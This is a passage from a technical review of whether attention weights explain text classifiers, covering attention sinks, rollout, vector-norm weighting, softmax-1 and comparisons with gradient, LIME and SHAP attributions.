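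*Is Attention Explanation?* (Bibal, Cardon and colleagues, 2022) surveys the literature, treats the question as unsettled and ends with directions for further work. Shorter summaries are often negative. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) sums up Jain and Wallace's two questions, whether attention correlates with other measures and whether different weights change predictions, with the answer "No, largely they do not". This is a fair summary of their paper but too simple as a verdict on attention. The correlations were around 0.65 or higher for classifiers with the averaging encoder, and diabetes records were an exception to the negative answer even with a recurrent encoder.

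In the joint talk in December 2023, Jain and Wiegreffe, one author from each side, agreed that both search procedures had found alternative maps, with varying success, and that the answer depends on the dataset and the model. They also agreed that attention in LSTM networks can be a faithful explanation under certain conditions. They then reinterpreted one of the output-change curves that the reply had treated as evidence for attention. Its steep rise suggests that the weights are hard to manipulate, but the changes in output are small throughout and results vary a lot between seeds, so the curve could equally suggest the opposite.

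The two had meanwhile worked together on a classifier that avoids part of the problem. It first applies a threshold to attention weights to select some of the text, then classifies using only that selection. The rest of the text can't influence the final step, so there is no need to rule out alternative attention maps. This design still doesn't explain why the first step selected those words.

They also agree that faithfulness is hard to evaluate because nobody knows the correct explanation to compare with, so researchers must persuade others that their chosen criteria are meaningful. Jacovi and Goldberg, who prefer to measure faithfulness by degrees, argued in 2020 that one more counterexample to attention, or to any other method, settles little. Both the 2025 study of court cases and *ICE* (2026) report their results as a matter of degree.

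## Can attention be read the same way in transformer classifiers?

Attention mostly can't be read the same way in transformer classifiers. The recurrent classifiers in the 2019 dispute computed one set of attention weights for each text, and the output layer used the resulting weighted sum. In BERT, each of the 144 heads computes a set of weights for every token, and many further computations separate most of these weights from the label. The largest weights also tend to fall on tokens that carry little information about the text.

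### How a transformer arrives at a label

BERT puts a classification token in front of the text and a separator token after it. The output layer classifies the text using only the classification token's vector from the last layer. A language model such as GPT-2 has a causal mask, so only the last token can attend to the whole text, and classifiers built on such models normally use that token's vector instead.

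Each layer sums the results of its heads and adds the token's old vector through the residual connection. It then rescales the total (layer normalisation) and passes it through a small feed-forward network, which has its own residual connection.

In the last layer, only the classification token's weights can affect the label. A head's grid for a 25-token sentence has 25 rows, and 24 of them help compute vectors that the output layer never uses. Ballout and colleagues found that most tokens in their arithmetic problems attended to the correct answer in layers 10, 11 and 12. If their model took its output from the classification token in the usual way, almost none of the pattern in layer 12, the last layer, could have influenced the prediction.

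The classification token's row in the last layer is the closest equivalent to the older heatmaps, but it doesn't show how much each word contributed to the decision. Suppose one head gives "dull" a weight of 0.60. That weight applies to the vector that eleven layers have produced at the position of "dull", which may also contain a lot of information about "plot". The other eleven heads in the layer have their own weights, and the 0.60 doesn't show how much this head adds to their combined output.

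The classification token could also have picked up information about "dull" in any of the eleven earlier layers. The residual connection carries that information past the last attention step, so the label can depend on "dull" even if every head in the last layer gives it almost no weight. Lee (2025), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers*, says residual connections slow the mixing because they add each token's own vector back after every round.

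### Heavy weight on separators

Clark and colleagues (2019) found that separators receive over half of the attention in BERT's layers 6 to 10, but they studied BERT before any training on a classification task. *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT* (2019) examined versions trained further on particular tasks. In the last layer, the classification token attended most to the separator for most tasks, and to punctuation for the other three. A heatmap of that token's attention would therefore be darkest on a symbol that appears in every text.

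Clark and colleagues suggest that attending to a separator works as a "no-op", a way for a head to do nothing. In one head in layer 8, for example, direct objects attend to their verbs, while words that aren't nouns mostly attend to the separator. The separator might instead gather a summary of the text, as a full stop may do in an LSTM, but Clark and colleagues doubt this because separators put more than 90% of their own attention on themselves and each other.

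Their gradient analysis supports this explanation. From layer 5 upwards, small changes to the weight on separators had very little effect on BERT's output. However, they measured the effect on predicting masked words, so a classifier trained from BERT might behave differently.

Unlike a large weight on padding, which suggests a fault, a large weight on a separator is normal and usually marks a token that contributes little. Rathore and colleagues' relation classifier falls between these two cases because it had no mask and learned to put unneeded weight on its padding.

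### Why the first token attracts attention

*Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, defines a sink as a token that receives a very large share of attention but contributes little. In BERT the sinks are mainly the separator and classification tokens. In large language models they are mainly the first token, and sometimes full stops and line breaks.

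The survey's formula for detecting sinks compares the total attention a token receives from all positions with the average over tokens. The survey mentions a threshold of 1,000 times the average. But the average is always one, because each row of the grid sums to one, and a token in a text of L tokens can't receive more than L. By that threshold, a 179-token film review could never contain a sink, even if its first token received all the attention. Anyone checking a classifier of short texts would need a much lower threshold.

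Su and colleagues also report that in LLaMA and other widely used language models, the first token receives the maximum attention in 98% of heads. The figure comes from *From Attention to Activation* (Kaul, Ma and colleagues, 2024), which gives it as an upper limit, "up to 98% of the time". It measures how often the first token ranks first, not how much weight it gets. In GPT-2 Medium, the first token ranked first for 76% of the combinations of token and head, and received 52% of all attention.

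Kaul and colleagues attribute the attention sink at the first token to the softmax and the causal mask together. The softmax forces idle heads to put their weight somewhere, and under the mask, the first token is the only one that every other token can attend to. When they trained a model without the mask among the first ten tokens, the sink moved to the fifth token.

In *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026) worked out how the smallest GPT-2 model produces its sink. They used 300 inputs, a third of them sentences from film reviews, and cut each to 40 tokens. GPT-2 adds a learned constant to every query vector. The first layer turns the code for position 1 into a vector with a few very large entries, and the parameters that produce the keys align this vector with the constant. Position 1 therefore gets a high score no matter which token is attending.

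They tested this by changing one part of the network at a time and measuring the attention from the second half of each text to position 1, averaged over layers 4 to 11.

| Change to the network | Average weight on position 1 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.563 |
| Embedding of the first token set to zero | 0.561 |
| Constant in the queries set to zero | 0.251 |
| Code for position 1 replaced with the code for position 2 | 0.017 |

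The first token receives almost the same attention whatever it is. GPT-2 doesn't need a special start token, so the sink may be the first word of the review. If the review begins with "Brilliant", a heatmap will show that word in dark red, but it would have shown "The" in much the same colour.

Other models must produce their sinks differently, because many lack one or more of these parts. Kaul and colleagues trained a GPT-2 model without position codes, and the first token still ranked first in 20% of cases, compared with 33% for a similar model with codes. Very large entries do occur in other models, however. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that many attention scores in LLaMA2-7B are negative, while tokens with such entries get slightly positive scores. After the softmax, this is enough to give those tokens most of the weight.

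### Hiding the sink

A sink makes every word in a heatmap look pale, so people often leave it out and rescale the remaining weights to sum to one. Ballout and colleagues did this with BERT's special tokens to make subtle patterns easier to see. If the sink's weight is 0.70, the other weights sum to 0.30, so a word's weight of 0.06 becomes 0.06 / 0.30 = 0.20. If the sink's weight is 0.95, a word's weight of 0.01 also becomes 0.20. Rescaling preserves the words' ranking by weight, but it multiplies their weights by about 3.3 in the first case and 20 in the second.

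This can distort an average over heads. Suppose head A is attending to the words and head B is nearly idle.

| | Sink | dull | plot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.15 |
| Head B | 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Average the heads, then hide the sink | hidden | 0.81 | 0.19 |
| Hide the sink in each head, then average | hidden | 0.52 | 0.48 |

Hiding the sink before averaging the heads gives an idle head as much influence on the heatmap as an active one. It is better to average the heads first and to print the hidden share of attention next to the heatmap.

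*A Primer in BERTology* (2020) argues that if attention to special tokens matters to the model's predictions, conclusions shouldn't be drawn from attention to the words alone. Whether it matters depends on what the special tokens add to the weighted sum, which their attention weights don't show.

### Weighting by the size of the vectors

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed a way to include what each token adds. A head's output for token i is

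y_i = Σ_j α_ij f(x_j)

where x_j is the vector at position j and f is the head's value transformation, including the matrix that maps the result back to the model's full width. Token j therefore adds the vector α_ij f(x_j). They measure its length, ‖α_ij f(x_j)‖, and use that in place of the weight.

With invented lengths, the earlier example might look like this.

| Token | Weight | Length of f(x) | Weight × length | Share of total |
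|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sink | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.035 | 9% |
| dull | 0.06 | 2.00 | 0.120 | 30% |
| Other words together | 0.24 | 1.00 each | 0.240 | 61% |

The sink drops from 70% to 9% without being hidden. The total of 0.395 also indicates that the head adds relatively little, which rescaled weights would not show.

Kobayashi and colleagues found this pattern when they ran 992 Wikipedia passages through BERT. For separators, attention weight and vector length had a rank correlation of −0.69. The separators with the largest weights tended to have the shortest vectors, and their contributions were small. This is good evidence for the no-op explanation. The correlation was −0.34 for the classification token, −0.25 for commas and full stops, and about zero for other tokens.

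Common words also had shorter vectors than rare ones, with a rank correlation of 0.75 between a word's frequency rank and the length of its vector. For attention weights, the correlation with frequency rank was 0.06. BERT thus reduces the contribution of common words such as "the", but an attention heatmap hardly shows this.

Kobayashi and colleagues tested a translation model against known alignments between German and English words. The weighted lengths produced more accurate alignments than the weights alone.

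A vector's length doesn't show its direction, though. Two long vectors can cancel each other out, and a long vector may have no bearing on the label. Unlike θ · h_t, the factor missing from the heatmap in the older classifiers, the length of f(x) has no sign and isn't tied to the label. The measure also describes only one attention step at a time, so it doesn't trace a vector in layer 12 back to the words that went into it.

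### Attention rollout

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed attention rollout to follow the weights back to the input. It has four steps:

1. Average the attention weights over the heads in each layer l to get one matrix, W_l.
2. Allow for the residual connection by mixing this matrix equally with the identity matrix I, which stands for each token keeping its own vector: A_l = 0.5 W_l + 0.5 I.
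3. Multiply the matrices from the last layer down to the first: R = A_L A_(L−1) … A_1.
4. Read the classification token's row of R, which gives each input token a share and sums to one.

The product adds up the values of all the paths from an input token to the classification token, where a path's value is the product of the weights along it.

For example, a two-layer network might process three tokens, the classification token, "plot" and "dull". In layer 2, the classification token's attention weights are 0.1 on itself, 0.8 on "plot" and 0.1 on "dull". In layer 1, the weights for "plot" are 0.2 on itself and 0.8 on "dull", and the other two tokens attend only to themselves. Averaging each attention matrix with the identity matrix changes the classification token's row in layer 2 to 0.55, 0.40 and 0.05, and the row for "plot" in layer 1 to 0, 0.60 and 0.40. Multiplying the two matrices then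 gives rollout scores of 0.40 × 0.60 = 0.24 for "plot" and 0.40 × 0.40 + 0.05 = 0.21 for "dull". The scores are close, even though the raw layer 2 weight on "plot" was eight times that on "dull", because much of the information that reached the classification token through "plot" came from "dull".

Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a six-layer transformer that predicts whether the next verb should be singular or plural. For "the key to the cabinets", the answer depends on "key". They replaced each word in turn with an unknown-word symbol, ranked the words by how much the predicted probability changed, and compared that ranking with the classification token's attention.

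| Rank correlation with the replacement test | Layer 1 | Layer 3 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw weights | 0.69 | −0.11 | 0.29 |
| Rollout | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.71 |

Rollout through all six layers did much better than the raw weights in the last layer. But the raw weights in the first layer, which still apply to separate words, did almost as well as rollout. The drop from 0.69 to 0.32 in layer 1 is also odd, because rollout there only halves every weight in the row and adds 0.5 to the classification token's weight on itself, so no other token's rank can change. These correlations evidently depend a lot on how one treats a single special token.

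The benefit nearly disappeared on sentiment classification. For 100 film-review sentences and a smaller version of BERT, the correlation with gradients was 0.09 for the last layer's raw weights and 0.13 for rollout. Abnar and Zuidema's other method, attention flow, treats the weights as pipe capacities and computes the maximum flow from each word. Its correlation was 0.14, but it takes far longer to compute. These correlations are too low to justify relying on any of the three methods to explain that classifier.

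Rollout also assumes that attention and the residual connection contribute equally. In *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021) tested this by splitting each token's updated vector into a part from the token itself and a part from other tokens, then computing the other tokens' share of the two parts' combined length. For BERT, this share would be 97.1% based on attention weights alone and 48.6% under rollout's assumption. Computed from the actual vectors, including the residual connection and layer normalisation, it averaged 18.8%. The average was 16.2% for RoBERTa, a related model, and film-review sentences showed the same trend as Wikipedia text.

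The assumed share can decide which word comes out on top. In the two-layer example, rollout gives these results:

| Share assumed for attention | Classification token | plot | dull |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no residual connection) | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.74 |
| 0.5 (rollout) | 0.55 | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| 0.19 (close to BERT's average) | 0.83 | 0.13 | 0.04 |

A single corrected share wouldn't solve the problem, because the share ranged from 1.3% to 61.3% across individual tokens in BERT. Kobayashi and colleagues' measurement also doesn't cover the feed-forward networks.

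Rollout also omits those networks, along with the sizes and directions of the value vectors. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026), which applies rollout to images, points out that rollout estimates contributions to the classification token regardless of which class scores highest. A rollout map therefore can't show whether "dull" counted for or against a positive label. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) treats rollout as a description of how attention passes information along, not of how the hidden states change.

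### Layer-wise attention tracing

Wu, Nguyen and Ong (2020), in *Structured Self-Attention Weights Encode Semantics in Sentiment Analysis*, developed a similar method specifically for sentiment. Their network has six transformer layers of eight heads, topped by a single attention layer of the older kind, which gives each position one weight. Layer-wise attention tracing starts from those weights and works downwards. In each head h, position i in layer l collects

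A_h(i)^l = Σ_j α_h(i→j)^l A_h(j)^(l+1)

Here A_h(j)^(l+1) is the amount that position j received from the layer above, and α_h(i→j)^l is the weight that j gave to i. At the bottom, the method adds up each word's amounts from the eight heads.

They applied it to film-review sentences with five sentiment labels, which the network classified with 47.5% accuracy, and to transcripts of people telling emotional stories from their lives. Words such as "painful" and "unsatisfying" had high average scores across the test reviews, as did "congratulations" and "comfortable" across the test stories, but common words such as "the" did not.

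For a more systematic check, they used a list of nearly 14,000 words that volunteers had rated from unpleasant to pleasant. Attention has no sign, so they expected high scores at both ends of the scale and low scores in the middle. They found this U-shape in both datasets (p < 0.001). Gradient scores showed no clear U-shape.

The relationship is real but weak. From the reported test statistics, the U-shape accounts for about 2% of the variation in scores among 2,335 review words and about 6% among 660 story words. Like the comparison with eye movements, it is evidence only of plausibility. Wu, Nguyen and Ong argue that the absence of a U-shape in gradients suggests that looking at attention alone has some value, but that would follow only if the words important to the network had to be the emotional ones.

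Like rollout, the tracing omits the feed-forward networks and the value vectors, but it omits the residual connections too. It also follows each head separately, as if head 3 in one layer received information only from head 3 in the layer below, although the network combines all eight heads between layers.

The last step distorts the scores further. The amounts for a text add up to eight, and the method applies a softmax to them instead of dividing by eight. In a 19-word sentence, a word that received no attention would still get about two thirds of the score of an average word.

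### Large language models as classifiers

A large language model can classify a review without an output layer for labels. The prompt contains the review and a question, and the program compares the probabilities of "positive" and "negative" as the next word. The last token's attention is spread over the instructions and any worked examples as well as the review, so the review's words receive only the attention that doesn't go to the sink or the rest of the prompt.

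The causal mask also makes rollout misleading in these models. If every token in "the plot was dull" spreads its attention equally over itself and the tokens before it, then after twelve layers rollout gives "the" 92% of the total and "dull" 0.4%, although no token gave "the" more attention than the others it could attend to. Information cannot come from later positions, so each multiplication moves more of the total towards the start. Abnar and Zuidema foresaw this and recommended first correcting for the number of tokens that each position can attend to.

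*AtMan* (2023) applied rollout to generative models by adding the target answer to the prompt and tracing attention from there. On a question-answering dataset, rollout's average precision at finding the relevant text was 23.1, compared with 73.7 for the paper's own method, which suppresses attention to one token at a time and measures the effect on the output. The same paper proposed the better-scoring method and had to adapt rollout for the test, which may have biased the comparison, but the gap is large.

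The 2026 study *ICE* is closer to classification because it used labelled sentence pairs. It found that plausible attention scores were no more faithful than others, so a sensible-looking attention map from a language model is no better evidence than one from an LSTM.

Newer models can also skip most of a long text. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (Lai, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a design in which a small separate component scores the text in blocks of 128 tokens and chooses 16 blocks for each token and group of heads. Everything outside those blocks gets a weight of exactly zero. A film review of a few hundred tokens fits within the 16 blocks, so none of it is skipped. But in a million-token input, a head can attend to only about 0.2% of the text for each token.

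A zero in such a map means that the block wasn't selected, but the attention weights don't show why. The text in that block may still have reached the output through another layer or group of heads. The attention sink also remains, since nearly every token selects the same early block.

### Would removing the sink improve the map?

Some designs get rid of most of the sink. Kaul and colleagues' version, softmax-1, adds one to the denominator:

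α_i = exp(s_i) / (1 + Σ_j exp(s_j))

With softmax-1, the weights can sum to less than one, so an idle head doesn't need a sink. If all four words in "the plot was dull" score −3, an ordinary softmax gives each word 0.25, while softmax-1 gives each 0.04, for a total of 0.17. With the original scores of 0, 1, 0 and 3, the softmax-1 total is 0.96. The total therefore helps show how much the head is taking from the text, as long as the weights aren't rescaled before plotting.

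In otherwise identical GPT-2 models, softmax-1 reduced the first token's share of attention from 46% to 4%, with no loss of performance. Kaul and colleagues argue for the design based on performance and easier model compression, so their argument doesn't establish that the remaining weights identify the words that led to a prediction.

The nearest evidence on that point is *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026), a mathematical study of a simplified model in which one token matters. Heads with softmax-1 focused more on that token than ordinary heads did. This is encouraging, but a real review has many weak clues, and the classifier's encoder mixes them.

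Other remedies could make the weights harder to interpret. Su and colleagues list Qwen3-Next among the models with gated attention, which multiplies a head's output by a factor that depends on the input. A head's attention map could then show a strong pattern even when its gate is close to zero and the head contributes little to the output. The reader would need to know the gate's value as well as the weights.

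These studies do not test whether any of these designs makes attention more informative in text classifiers. A direct test would train the same classifier twice, once with an ordinary softmax and once with softmax-1, then delete the most attended words from each test review and count how often the predicted label changes. Each network would also need a baseline in which randomly chosen words are deleted.

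## Do other ways of scoring words do better?

Other ways of scoring words generally do better than raw attention in tests on classifiers built from BERT. Results on large language models are mixed, and attention sometimes does best.

Bastings and Filippova (2020) argue in *The elephant in the interpretability room* that researchers should have asked this question sooner. Jain and Wallace judged attention partly by its agreement with gradients, and Bastings and Filippova ask why anyone who trusts gradients enough to check attention against them wouldn't use gradients as the explanation. Their intended user is a developer who wants to know which input words mattered most to one prediction. Gradients and similar scores usually cover the whole computation from the word embeddings to the output, whereas an attention weight describes only one step.

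### What the alternatives compute

Gradient times input takes the dot product of a word's embedding with the plain gradient described earlier, which gives a signed estimate of the word's effect on the class score. It needs one forward and one backward pass through the network.

Gradients can shrink towards zero when a model is already confident, even at words that matter. Integrated gradients avoids relying on that single gradient by starting from a neutral baseline, such as embeddings of all zeros, and moving to the real text in equal steps. For each word, it averages the gradients along the way and takes the dot product of that average with the difference between the word's embedding and the baseline. With twenty steps, this takes twenty forward and backward passes.

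LIME deletes random sets of words from the text, records the classifier's output for each altered version, and fits a linear model to those outputs. Each word's score is its coefficient in the linear model. LIME needs a forward pass for every altered version but no access to the classifier's internals.

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players. A word's value is a weighted average of how much the output changes when the word is added to each possible subset of the other words. A text of 15 words has 32,768 subsets, so methods such as Kernel SHAP sample them, again with a forward pass for each altered text.

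Attention times gradient multiplies each attention weight by the derivative of the class score with respect to that weight. One version, Grad-SAM, sets negative derivatives to zero and adds up the products over all heads and layers. Computing the scores takes one forward and one backward pass. In the older classifiers with a single attention layer, the product is each position's contribution to the class score, α_t (θ · h_t).

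Relevance propagation starts with the class score and passes it backwards, using a rule for each kind of layer to divide the score among that layer's inputs. *Learning to Explain* (2026) describes Chefer and colleagues' version for transformers, which combines such rules with the gradients of the attention weights. It needs a special backward pass and hand-written rules.

In *DeepFaith*, Guo, Ding and colleagues (2025) timed several methods on a transformer that sorts AG News stories by topic. In this table, occlusion deletes one word at a time.

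| Method | Milliseconds per text |
|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.7 |
| Occlusion | 25.7 |
| Integrated gradients, 20 steps | 58.5 |
| Kernel SHAP, 10 altered texts | 107.0 |
| LIME, 10 altered texts | 112.4 |

Ten altered texts are very few for estimating a separate coefficient for every word in a review, so the last two methods would need more computation in practice.

### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

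Most comparisons take the words that a method ranks highest and use two scores. Let f(x) be the probability of the label the model predicted for text x, and r the chosen words:

comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without r)

sufficiency = f(x) − f(r alone)

A good scoring method has high comprehensiveness, because removing the words the classifier relies on should lower the predicted probability, and low sufficiency, because those words alone should preserve it.

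The three-item text from the erasure tests has attention weights of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10 and polarity scores of 0.1, −3.0 and 0.5. The classifier gives it a 69% probability of being negative. Attention ranks the first item highest, while attention times gradient ranks the second highest. In a classifier with no encoder, deleting an item only rescales the other weights, and the two choices score as follows.

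| Chosen item | Probability of negative without it | Comprehensiveness | Probability of negative with it alone | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (attention) | 89% | −0.21 | 48% | 0.21 |
| Second (attention × gradient) | 46% | 0.23 | 95% | −0.26 |

The second item is better on both scores, and the first item's comprehensiveness is even negative.

Small differences in definition can change this result. *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (El Kacemi, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag, 2026) ignores the sign of the change in the model's confidence. On that definition, the first item's comprehensiveness would be 0.21, almost as good as the second item's 0.23. Attention would have the better sufficiency score, 0.21 against 0.26, where lower is better. This is because the second item alone makes the model more confident than the full text does,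 and the definition treats that increase the same as a decrease.

Papers also scale their scores differently. Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke (2025), in *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers*, add up the changes for the top 10%, 20% and 50% of words, but their formula divides the sum of these three changes by five. A perfect score would be 0.6, so their figures can't be compared directly with those from other papers.

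### The formulas for a one-layer classifier

In *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau worked out how attention, gradients and LIME are related in a simple classifier. The classifier has one attention layer with several heads and a linear output layer. Each head uses the query of the classification token. There are no residual connections or feed-forward network.

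With a single head, let a_t be the attention score of word t, α_t its weight, s_t its polarity score (here the output layer applied to the word's value vector) and S the class score, Σ α_t s_t. Their first theorem then becomes

gradient at word t = α_t [u + (s_t − S) w]

The vectors u and w are the same for every word. The dot product of u with the word's embedding is s_t, and that of w is a_t, so

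gradient × input = α_t [s_t + (s_t − S) a_t]

The first term in the bracket is the word's polarity. The second reflects how changing a word's embedding also changes its attention weight. Both formulas contain the attention weight as a factor, as in Jain and Wallace's averaging classifier. Lopardo and colleagues warn that the resulting agreement between attention and gradients may not hold in deeper models.

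Their second theorem concerns LIME, which in this analysis replaces deleted words with an unknown-word symbol. For long texts, a word's LIME coefficient is approximately

1.5 × (α_t s_t − α′_t s′_t)

where α′_t and s′_t are the weight and polarity score of the unknown-word symbol at the same position. If that symbol contributes nothing, LIME ranks words by their contributions to the class score.

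When a model has several heads, both theorems combine each head's weights with that head's own values before averaging. Averaging the attention weights first, as many heatmaps do, loses the link between each head's weights and its values. In one review that Lopardo and colleagues show, attention ranks "popular" highest, while all the methods give "questionable" a high score. Only LIME and gradient times input mark "questionable" as negative.

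The theorem about LIME assumes that the text fills a small part of a very long input window and that the model doesn't mask the unused positions. Padding then receives nearly all the attention, so replacing some words hardly changes the weights of the others. In a classifier that masks the padding, replacing half the words could change the remaining weights a good deal, and the simple formula might fit less well. The theorem also requires every word in the text to be different, though the researchers found a good match on reviews with repeated words.

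### Results for BERT and smaller classifiers

Eggen and colleagues made the most direct recent comparison. They applied 13 scoring methods and a random baseline to BERT models trained on film-review sentences (SST-2), full IMDb reviews and AG News. They measured comprehensiveness, sufficiency and how often the model kept its prediction when given only the top-scoring 20% of words.

Methods that change the input and compute Shapley values did consistently well, followed by methods that combine attention with gradients. Attention alone did notably worse. Eggen and colleagues say this is partly to be expected, because the three scores measure effects on the output, while attention weights mostly describe relations between words. This explains the result, but it doesn't make the attention heatmap more useful to readers, who want to know what affected the output.

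One of the attention-and-gradient methods came close to SHAP, with a difference within the uncertainty. It takes the attention weights from the classification token, multiplies them by their positive gradients and computes Shapley values from the products. Because it defines the value of a set of words as the sum of their products, each word's Shapley value is its own product, and the Shapley step doesn't change the ranking. A developer could get the same result by multiplying the attention weights by their positive gradients, which takes one forward and one backward pass.

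Guo and colleagues ranked nine methods on ten measures of faithfulness. They left out raw attention, but their results help in choosing among the alternatives. The table gives the average ranks of seven of the methods, where 1 is best. Gradient SHAP is a gradient-based approximation to Shapley values, and DeepFaith is their own method, a network trained to produce the scores.

| Method | IMDb, LSTM | IMDb, transformer | AG News, LSTM | AG News, transformer |
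|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFaith | 2.3 | 2.1 | 2.9 | 2.7 |
| Occlusion | 4.6 | 3.6 | 2.9 | 2.7 |
| Gradient SHAP | 4.4 | 4.0 | 2.9 | 4.2 |
| Integrated gradients | 3.3 | 5.6 | 4.9 | 5.9 |
| Plain gradient | 5.2 | 5.9 | 4.7 | 5.8 |
| Kernel SHAP | 5.0 | 5.5 | 6.4 | 3.9 |
| LIME | 7.7 | 6.8 | 4.6 | 4.5 |

DeepFaith was trained to produce scores that match the effects of removing words, which is what the ten measures test, so its lead is less impressive than it looks. Occlusion, which needs no training, still equalled it on both AG News models. Integrated gradients was the best existing method for the IMDb LSTM but worse than most for the AG News transformer. LIME and Kernel SHAP each used only ten altered texts, so their results are little evidence of how well either method can perform.

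El Kacemi and colleagues compared SHAP with integrated gradients on LegalBERT, a version of BERT for legal text, which predicted alleged violations in European Court of Human Rights cases. When the model received only the top 10% of tokens, the sufficiency scores were 0.128 for SHAP and 0.124 for integrated gradients. With the top 1%, both were about 0.129. Keeping ten times as many tokens made almost no difference, so the scores may depend more on how LegalBERT responds to a nearly empty text than on which tokens remain. Comparing these scores with those for randomly chosen tokens would have tested this.

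They then retrained the model with a penalty meant to reduce stereotyping. Its F1 score changed little, from 0.670 to 0.656, but the sufficiency scores at 10% rose to 0.180 for SHAP and 0.257 for integrated gradients. Two methods that look equally good on one classifier may therefore differ on another with the same architecture and similar accuracy, although the integrated-gradients score varied a lot between training runs.

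### Results for large language models

Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, tested raw attention from the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct. They used "soft" versions of the two scores. They set each word's embedding to zero at random, with a probability that depends on the word's score, instead of removing a fixed set of words. They then measured how far the model's probabilities for the label word moved. Higher is better for both soft scores.

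Attention came first or second out of nine methods on sufficiency for both models on both sentiment datasets, IMDb and SST-2. On comprehensiveness, it came second for one model and fourth for the other on IMDb, and eighth for both on SST-2. But random scores came first for one model and second for the other in that SST-2 test, so we can't learn much about attention from it.

The sufficiency results are evidence in attention's favour, but the methods did better than random scores only when more than about half of the words remained. None of them reliably found a small group of words that was enough for the prediction.

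*Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) reports a similar difficulty with IMDb reviews. It compared its own method with last-layer attention, average attention, rollout and several gradient methods on the same Llama model, and all the competing methods did much worse on IMDb. Gradient times input, for example, had a summary score of 29.15 on reading-comprehension questions and only 1.69 on IMDb. The score is the difference between two masking results. The paper attributes the drop to sentiment being spread over many words. A short list of important words may be a poor explanation for such a review, whichever method produces it.

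### Can these scores be trusted?

Both scores share the weakness of erasure tests. Bastings and Filippova acknowledge that the probability may fall because the altered text is strange rather than because an important word is gone. Sufficiency is especially prone to this problem, since a model that receives only the top 10% of words gets mask symbols for the other 90% of its input. Soft removal makes the test less abrupt, but Huang and Chan accept that the altered embeddings may still differ from those of natural text.

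The problem also favours occlusion, LIME and SHAP, because they compute their scores from the model's output on texts with missing words, and comprehensiveness and sufficiency test the model on the same kind of text. A word that matters only because its absence confuses the model would get a high score from these methods and then appear important in the tests. This is the same kind of circularity as in Serrano and Smith's test of gradient rankings, and it probably accounts for some of SHAP's lead over attention.

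The alternatives don't agree with one another either. Lopardo and colleagues cite Neely and colleagues, who found little correlation between explanation methods and argued against using agreement as a test unless the correct explanation is known. This weakens the case for judging attention by its agreement with gradients. It also means that a developer who replaces attention still has to choose among the other methods.

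The choice of measure can reverse a ranking. Huang and Chan first applied the original soft sufficiency score, which doesn't control how many words are kept, to Llama on IMDb. Random scores ranked first with 0.132, ahead of integrated gradients with 0.089 and attention with 0.052. But random scores had kept about 80 words per review on average, compared with 18 for integrated gradients and 17 for attention. When Huang and Chan adjusted the scores so that every method kept the same expected number of words, random scores came last for both language models.

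Implementation matters as well. Guo and colleagues tested feature ablation and occlusion. According to their settings, both methods remove one feature at a time, yet on the AG News transformer feature ablation had an average rank of 8.5 and occlusion had 2.7. The two implementations may have defined a feature differently, for example as a whole word in one and a single number in the embeddings in the other. A developer choosing a method by name could easily miss that difference.

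### What attention still offers

Attention weights take almost no extra computation, but Bastings and Filippova reply that a gradient takes only one line of code and one more pass. The 0.7 milliseconds that Guo and colleagues measured supports them. Computing time is a better argument against SHAP or LIME, which may need hundreds of passes for each text.

A stronger argument for using attention weights is that they are part of the computation. Eggen and colleagues maintain that an explanation of a transformer should use the mechanisms known to be central to it. But their results favour combining attention with other measures, since multiplying the weights by gradients improved them considerably.

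Huang and Chan's own method also combines measures. It multiplies an attention-based weight for each token by the dot product of the token's value vector and the gradient of the output, then sets negative results to zero. In a one-layer classifier that gradient is θ, so with ordinary attention weights the method would give the positive part of each word's contribution. The method had the best average comprehensiveness for both language models, but no method was clearly best on sufficiency.

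Bastings and Filippova don't reject attention entirely. They think it is worth studying what attention heads do, and they cite an experiment in which people completed a task faster with attention that had received extra supervision than with random or ordinary attention. But for translation, where the weights first seemed informative, they cite a 2019 study by Ding and colleagues in which gradient-based scores matched words across languages better than attention did.
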